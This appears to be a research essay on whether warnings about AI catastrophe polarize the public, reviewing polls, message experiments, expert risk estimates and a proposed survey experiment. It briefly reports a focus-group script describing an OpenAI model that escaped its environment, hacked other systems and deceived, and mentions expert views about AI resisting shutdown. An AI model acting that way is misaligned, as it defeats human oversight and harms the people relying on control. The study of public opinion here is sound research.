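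Voters had not yet decided which party to trust on AI. In an NBC News poll that The Greek Courier (2026) reported in March, 20% thought Republicans were better at handling AI and 19% thought Democrats were. Both figures were lower than for any other issue in the poll. Bill McInturff, a Republican pollster whose firm helped conduct it, called the issue "up for grabs". In AP-NORC's September poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party to do a good job. Only about half of the people in each party thought their own side would handle AI better, according to Ortutay and Sanders.

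### Advocacy pluralism or the start of sorting

Advocacy pluralism requires advocates with varied values on each side of a debate. In the debate over AI, they were mainly among those who warned about it. An egalitarian who feared AI could look to Sanders, and a hierarchist could look to Bannon. The best-known voices on the other side were Trump and technology investors, so a Democrat would have had a harder time finding a trusted figure who opposed a slowdown. This difference helps explain why many Republicans shared Democrats' concerns while Democrats were fairly united in wanting more regulation.

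Republican voters' resistance to Trump's position is the best evidence against partisan sorting. More than a year into his presidency, 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and only 9% thought it had done too much. Views of AI scientists were also less partisan than views of climate scientists, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, which describes a study published in June 2025. The study's lead author, Dror Walter, said that AI had not become politicized in the United States, "at least not yet". However, the public thought worse of AI scientists than of climate scientists, mainly because people believed AI scientists' work was having unintended consequences. AI experts may therefore face distrust from both parties.

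The best evidence for sorting is that the clearest divisions were over speed and regulation, the questions on which Trump had taken a side. YouGov (2026) also found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to trust AI in February 2026, although most people in both parties did not trust it. Castelo and Ward had found the opposite pattern by ideology in 2021. The two studies used different samples and questions, so this does not prove that the two sides have changed places, but Pew's results also show Democrats catching up with Republicans in how worried they were.

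On balance, the debate in late 2026 was closer to advocacy pluralism on whether AI is dangerous, but closer to sorting on what the government should do about it. An expert warning that AI could cause a catastrophe is about the danger, but most people who give such warnings also want to slow AI down or regulate it more strictly. If Republican leaders came to treat the warnings as arguments for Democratic policies, Republican voters would have a reason to doubt them, which they mostly lacked in 2026.

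## What experiments on messages about AI catastrophe show

Polls record what Republicans and Democrats think about AI, but finding out how a warning changes their opinions takes an experiment. Several researchers have randomly assigned people to read about AI catastrophe, and the readers usually became a little more worried on average. It is much less clear whether the opinions of people with different values moved further apart, because the researchers mostly reported averages for all participants. No published experiment on AI catastrophe appears to have combined balanced information with Kahan's worldview scales, as the nanotechnology experiment did.

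### Headlines, articles and arguments

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest tests, three experiments with 10,800 Americans and Britons run between February and June 2024. Participants came from an online panel, and the samples were balanced for ideology and gender. One group read five headlines and opening lines that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

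The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale the increase was 0.31, which was not significant after a correction for the number of tests. Participants rated how likely it was that AI would cause "or be capable of causing" the harm, so some may have concluded only that a catastrophe was possible.

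Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a common complaint that warnings about AI catastrophe distract society from the harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of this. Participants stayed more worried about present harms than about extinction, whichever headlines they read.

Their main results don't compare liberals with conservatives. An average increase of 0.28 could mean that both moved by 0.28, or that liberals moved by 0.56 and conservatives not at all. The researchers have posted their data, so anyone could check this without a new survey, and the third experiment is large enough to make the check useful. If its 4,800 participants were spread evenly over four groups, 2,400 of them read either the existential headlines or nothing. That gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.23 standard deviations between the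 effects on liberals and conservatives. The polarization between individualists and communitarians in 2006 was about 0.3, although worldview is not the same as ideology.

Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles that differed in emotional tone. Every article explained that future AI could cause a disaster if malicious people used it or if it escaped human control. One focused on the danger, another on efforts to reduce it, and the third moved from fear to hope. The frightening article raised estimates of the risk most, even though readers found it less credible. Among its readers, 9% gave existential risk the highest possible rating, compared with 2% of the control group.

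All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI, and the differences among them were not significant. The frightening article raised support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most. Johanna's summary doesn't break the results down by party. Each tone was tested with only one article, so something other than fear may have produced part of the frightening article's effect.

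These warnings were all one-sided. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal poll that came closer to balanced information. About 570 Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI would make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it. Each then read one of eleven arguments and estimated it again.

In the first round, people saw counterarguments listed below each argument, and 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. Chance alone would produce a split as uneven as 21 to 7 only about once in 80 tries. The 500 people in the main round saw no counterarguments. Of these, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. But the group did not randomly assign people to the rounds, so the counterarguments may not fully explain the difference between them.

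If they are, a balanced text about AI could change average opinion, even though the one about nanotechnology did not. The people in this poll began with an average estimate of 24%. Someone who already thinks the risk is high may reasonably lower their estimate after reading good reasons on each side.

Other results of the poll are reasons for caution. People rated a decoy argument about AI's contribution to music the third most compelling of the eleven. The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates. This is discouraging for expert-baseline messaging, but only about 45 people in the main round would have read each argument.

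Prior familiarity may matter more than the wording. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a discussion at Harvard in March 2026. Soares, who heads an institute that warns of extinction from AI, presented the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Kestin, a Harvard physicist, raised counterarguments. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The survey had no comparison group, and people who choose to attend such a talk are unusual, so the size of the increase is weak evidence of how the public would respond.

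The differences within the audience are more useful. People who had heard little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average, and those who had heard a great deal raised theirs by 3. The ten self-described experts lowered theirs by an average of 4 points, though only two of them changed their estimates. The groups began with similar estimates and ended further apart, which is polarization by the definition used here, but the most likely reason is that the newcomers had more to learn. Individualists knew more about nanotechnology than communitarians did in 2006, so an experiment on worldview also has to measure familiarity, or researchers could mistake an effect of familiarity for an effect of worldview.

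In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. People repeatedly saw four messages chosen at random from a set of 18 short ones, and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. Trump voters responded more than others to messages about weapons of mass destruction.

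Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about everyday harms. But they measured which messages people prefer, and even the least preferred message can change what its readers believe. Hoes and Gilardi's readers were less concerned about extinction than about present harms, yet headlines about existential risk still changed their views. The preference ranking is therefore better evidence about which messages will draw people to a petition than about which will inform them.

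### Warnings with names and parties attached

Kahan's messenger experiment suggested that the speaker could matter more than the argument. The nearest equivalent for AI catastrophe is Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), which reports how conservative and liberal men and women in focus groups reacted to scripts about AI risk. The first script, in July, cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

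For the second round, in August, the firm replaced the three names with an account of a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its closed environment, hacked others and used deception. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Catastrophe no longer seemed far-fetched to them, and the firm describes the persuasive effect as sizable.

The Engagious focus groups are weak evidence that messages about events unite people who are divided by messages from experts. Engagious gives no sample size or figures, had no control group, and changed other parts of the script at the same time, including adding an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction. The focus groups do raise the specific, testable possibility that a warning from company heads works better on liberals.

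That result is slightly surprising. According to The Washington Times (2026), Republicans and Democrats had similar views of AI companies in 2024, but Republicans have since come to like them more and Democrats less. If people simply believed the speakers they liked, conservatives should have been more receptive. Perhaps liberals believed the warning because they already favored regulation, or because it seemed to go against the speakers' interests.

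Opponents of a message can also attack its source. In an experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short notice that the chatbot was biased against the participant's party reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by 28%. Suppose an expert warning about AI would raise everyone's concern by 5 points, but critics convince Republicans that the experts are biased against them. If this reduced the warning's effect by the same 28%, concern would rise by 3.6 points among Republicans and 5 among Democrats. The gap between the parties would widen by 1.4 points, although the warning would keep most of its effect on Republicans.

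Party labels don't always outweigh the content of a position. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, many of them in Republican states, and randomly varied a hypothetical candidate's party and stance on AI. Both Trump voters and Harris voters said they would be more likely to support candidates who wanted to make AI companies liable for harms to children. But harm to children is easier to agree on than extinction, and people predict their own votes poorly.

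Toscano and Stone also showed people quotations about AI with the speakers' names removed. Sixty percent agreed with a statement by Pope Leo XIV that developers must cultivate moral discernment, and 32% agreed with one by the investor Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation. Toscano and Stone did not show other people the same quotations with the names attached, so they did not directly measure how much knowing the speaker affects agreement.

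### What an expert baseline would contain

A message based on expert opinion has to begin with the question the experts were asked. Published estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe vary widely, and much of the difference comes from their covering different events and time periods.

| Source | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 survey of AI researchers, quoted by Kestin and Soares | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date given | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
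| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI directly causes the deaths of over 10% of humanity within five years | By 2100 | Median 2% if AI progresses slowly, 10% if rapidly |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | By 2030 | Median 0.08% if slowly, 1% if rapidly |
| Saeri and colleagues, experts | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, from dangerous AI capabilities | Late 2025 to late 2030 | Mean 21.5% |
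| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By 2050 | Median 62% |

The second, third and last rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which reports a survey from May and June 2026. The fourth comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which consulted 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. Its figure for the next five years is 21.5%, while the Institute's experts gave 1% for 2030, even with rapid progress. The two panels may not disagree, because a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count as a catastrophe for Saeri and colleagues but fall far short of the Institute's threshold.

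Researchers disagree even when they answer the same question. In the 2023 survey, the mean estimate was more than three times the median, so a minority must have given very high estimates. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, mentions two well-known computer scientists at the extremes. Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun puts it at effectively zero. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024, but its *FAQ* on its methods describes those results as still to come.

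Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief. One group saw AI as a controllable tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves, while the other saw future AI as an agent that will develop drives such as self-preservation. The less worried experts were also less familiar with ideas from AI safety research, which Field takes as a reason to explain those ideas better. This interpretation reverses the familiarity hypothesis, with knowledge leading to worry instead of approval. It has the same weakness, because people who already feared AI had more reason to study its dangers. Field also recruited most of the safety researchers from a fellowship for people working on the subject.

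A useful expert baseline would therefore give the event, the period, a typical estimate, the spread around it and the main reasons for the spread. It should also show how the estimate depends on the pace of progress, which changes the Institute's median for 2100 by a factor of five. Writers could easily mistakenly present a confidence interval as the range of opinion. Saeri and colleagues report an interval from 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities, but this interval expresses uncertainty about the average, and individual experts differed far more.

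Under the mental-models approach, the message should then concentrate on what the public gets wrong. Whether it should raise or lower people's estimates depends on the event. The Americans in the AI Impacts poll gave a median of 11% for extinction or disempowerment, about twice the researchers' 5%. For the much smaller disaster in the table's last row, the public's median was 35% and the experts' was 62%. An accurate message might calm many people about extinction while alarming them about lesser accidents and attacks. The comparison is rough because the samples and wordings differ, but campaigners who expect experts' estimates to frighten the public should check what the public already believes.

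This may explain why the argument from expert opinion did so badly in the AI Impacts poll. The argument was that experts gave substantial credence, "e.g. 5%", to human extinction. As a commenter on the poll suggested, people who started with a higher estimate may have lowered it toward that number. If so, the argument persuaded them, but in the opposite direction from the one intended.

### Why a range is a different message from a consensus

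Telling people that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change corrects a single number that most people underestimate, and the message is hard to read as support for the other side. A range is easier to read selectively. If people hear that experts' estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe run from nearly zero to nearly certain, those who distrust regulation can remember the skeptics and those who distrust industry can remember the alarmed, without either group misquoting the message.

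The consensus trials are a poor guide to how people would respond to expert disagreement, because their message gave people little opportunity to choose among experts. Kahan's study of who counts as an expert is a closer parallel, since it varied which side the scientist took.

Experts agree more on some other claims about AI risk. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In Field's sample, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Either fact could support a message that sounds much like the one about climate scientists.

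A campaign that quoted only the 77% would be accurate but misleading, because 43% of the same sample agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. The two figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the experts must have thought both that the danger deserved attention and that people exaggerated it. A critic could also quote the 43% against the campaign.

The 2023 statement is about priorities and gives no probability, so its signatories could agree on it while holding very different views of the odds. Members of the public can also reject it without disputing any fact. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. The most common reason for disagreeing, given by 36% of those who did, was that other problems mattered more, often climate change. Information about experts'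 estimates would not settle that disagreement.

### How AI differs from nanotechnology in 2006

The nanotechnology results apply to AI only so far as people approach the two subjects in similar ways. By 2026 they mostly did not.

| | Nanotechnology, 2006 | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge | 81% had heard little or nothing | 78% had heard at least a moderate amount |
| Personal use | Mostly unknowing, in products such as sunscreen | 67% had used AI in the past month |
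| Prior opinions | Few people had firm ones | About half more concerned than excited; opinions only partly settled |
| Visible advocates | Hardly any | Company heads, politicians and online creators |
| Links to party | No gap before people read the text | Almost none in general worry, about 22 points on speed and regulation |

The figures for knowledge and use of AI are from the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), which surveyed 1,330 citizens in February and March. Two short paragraphs add proportionately less when people already know something about a subject, so a balanced text would probably move opinion of AI less than it moved opinion of nanotechnology. But people can know about AI without knowing the argument that it could cause a catastrophe. Most have used a chatbot or seen one used, but far fewer can explain why a system might resist being switched off. Many people may know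 almost as little about that argument as they did about nanotechnology.

Using AI could make people either more or less worried about catastrophe. Someone who relies on a chatbot every day has a vivid example of AI as a helpful tool and may find the idea of catastrophe absurd. Another user may have grown more uneasy while watching the systems improve. Neither experience is strong evidence about future systems, but both will affect how readers respond to a text. Kahan's participants had no comparable experience with nanotechnology.

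Prior opinions make classic biased assimilation more likely. About a quarter of voters already think extinction from AI is likely, so they have a definite belief to protect. Prior opinions also make a large shift in opinion less likely, which is one reason to expect a smaller effect than in 2006.

The biggest change is who delivers the message. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes groups that pay online creators to warn about extinction. One group's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. An episode of the science program *SciShow* sponsored by ControlAI, a campaign group, drew 1.8 million. Most of the warning's audience will hear it from someone whose manner and politics they can guess at. Kahan's 2007 experiment, which used fictional experts, is therefore a better model for AI messages than the 2006 experiment,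 which used anonymous text.

### The case that messages would inform people

Republicans and Democrats start with similar views about AI risk. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 84% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats considered AI at least somewhat risky for society. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters by an advocacy group, found that majorities in both parties supported mandatory safety standards. Members of either party can therefore accept an expert's warning that advanced AI could be dangerous without abandoning a position that defines them.

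Experiments on other subjects support the same conclusion. Messages about gun control and climate change, for example, rarely moved people away from the position the message supported. The parties differ less on AI, so it would be odd if messages about it met more resistance. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines and Johanna's articles show that a brief text can raise concern about AI catastrophe.

The averages don't show how each political group reacted. They could reflect liberals and conservatives updating in parallel, or a strong reaction among liberals and none among conservatives. The main evidence for parallel updating, the more hopeful reading, is Engagious' second round, in which conservatives also took the danger seriously after hearing about a real incident. That evidence is weak because it comes without figures.

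### The case that messages would sort people

Warnings about AI catastrophe usually come with calls for regulation, which the parties already disagree about. Conservatives in Engagious' focus groups accepted regulation grudgingly. They preferred specific measures to the general idea of "more regulation", and some of the men worried that China would not restrain itself. Listeners who expect a warning to end in a call for regulation can avoid that conclusion by doubting the danger.

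Kahan's experiments suggest that balanced text and experts who disagree can both divide people, even on a subject that isn't partisan. On AI, Engagious's first script persuaded liberals more than conservatives. DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment shows how critics could widen such a difference by telling people the source is biased against them.

Expert disagreement adds to the risk of polarization, because a range of estimates lets every group cite a respectable authority. The experts themselves may be sorting into camps. Field observes that the debate has begun to turn tribal, with each side calling the other names such as "doomer" or "accelerationist". If the public learns those labels along with the estimates, it will associate each estimate with a kind of person.

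None of this evidence comes from a controlled test of a message about AI catastrophe on people with different worldviews. The effects in related experiments were also modest, and even the source attack left 72% of the persuasion intact. The warning is more likely to move both groups in the same direction by unequal amounts, widening the gap between them a little each time they hear it, than to turn one group against it.

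### A test that would tell them apart

An experiment with four conditions could settle much of this. Everyone would answer Kahan's worldview questions and say how much they had heard about AI and about arguments that it could cause a catastrophe. The researchers would then randomly assign people to one of the following:

- no information beyond a short definition of advanced AI
- balanced information about AI, in the same format as the 2006 text
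- an expert-range message with no named source
- the same expert-range message, presented by advocates of varied values

The expert-range message might read: "Experts disagree about whether AI will cause a global catastrophe, meaning the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. A typical expert puts the chance by 2100 at about 2% if AI improves slowly and about 10% if it improves rapidly. Some think the chance is close to zero, and others think it is very high. The more worried experts think society will have too little time to adapt. Others expect smaller accidents to prompt governments to act before a catastrophe happens."

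In the last condition, two advocates would explain the lower estimates and two would explain the higher ones. Each pair would include one person who seems hierarchical and individualist and one who seems egalitarian and communitarian. Kahan's group never tested this full form of advocacy pluralism.

Afterward, people would answer the 2006 question about whether the risks outweigh the benefits, estimate the chance of catastrophe, and say what they think a typical expert would estimate. The last question matters because people can learn what experts think without adopting it. The hypotheses predict different results:

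| Hypothesis | Balanced information | Expert-range message | Same message from varied advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity hypothesis | People who knew little become more favorable to AI | The same | The same |
| Correction toward experts | No clear prediction, as the text gives no estimate | People far above or below the experts move closer to them, and the gap narrows | The same |
| Parallel updating | Both groups move together or stay put, and the gap is unchanged | The same | The same, unless people follow the advocate who resembles them |
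| Cultural cognition | The gap widens while the average hardly moves | The gap widens, as each group credits the estimates that suit it | The gap is smaller than with the unnamed message |

Correction and polarization can look alike because both may move groups in opposite directions. Suppose one group puts the chance of catastrophe at 3% and another at 25%, and both move a fifth of the way toward 10%. They end at 4.4% and 22%. One estimate rose and the other fell, but the gap between them shrank from 22 points to 17.6. The difference in differences distinguishes correction from polarization, and here it is negative because the gap shrank.

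The main practical question is how many people the experiment needs. Take two conditions of equal size with N people in total, and split them at the median of a worldview scale. Each of the four resulting groups has N/4 people. If answers have a standard deviation of s, the difference in differences has a variance of 4 × s² ÷ (N/4), or 16s²/N, and a standard error of 4s/√N. For an 80% chance of a significant result in a two-tailed test at the 5% level, the true effect, d, must be about 2.8 standard errors. So d = 11.2s/√N, which gives:

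N ≈ (11.2 × s ÷ d)²

The 2006 estimate for individualists and communitarians was 0.27. With a plausible standard deviation of 0.9, the first calculation gives (11.2 × 0.9 ÷ 0.27)², or about 1,400 people.

| Difference in differences | People needed for two conditions | People needed for all four |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 1,400 | 2,800 |
| 0.135 | 5,600 | 11,200 |

Detecting an effect half as large requires four times the sample. The second row is the safer plan because a small experiment tends to reach significance only when chance has enlarged its estimate, so the true effect in 2006 may well have been below 0.27. The original experiment, with 350 readers, had only about a 60% chance of detecting an effect of 0.27 in a two-tailed test, and about a 20% chance of detecting half that. A sample of 11,200 is feasible, since Hoes and Gilardi recruited close to that number across their three experiments.

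Testing each of the three messages against the control group, with a correction for making three comparisons, would raise the required sample from 11,200 to about 15,000 people. Using the whole worldview scale instead of splitting it at the median would reduce the 11,200 by about a third, if the effect grows steadily along the scale. Also asking people for their opinions some weeks before the experiment would reduce it by around 40%, if the two sets of answers correlate at about 0.64, as people's expectations of AI did in the Annenberg surveys. Comparing only hierarchical individualists with egalitarian communitarians would discard half the sample, which would double the number of people needed to detect an effect of the same size.

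The fourth condition differs from the third in two ways, because its advocates are both visible and varied. Either difference could explain a smaller gap, and a larger sample would not separate the two. A fifth condition, with the advocates on the sides that people expect, would separate them but require another 2,800 participants.

A result near zero would also be useful if the sample were large. With 1,400 people in two conditions, the 95% interval extends about 0.19 on either side of the estimate, so an estimate of zero would rule out an effect as large as the one in 2006 but not an effect half that size. With 5,600 people, the interval extends about 0.09 on either side, and an estimate of zero would rule out both.
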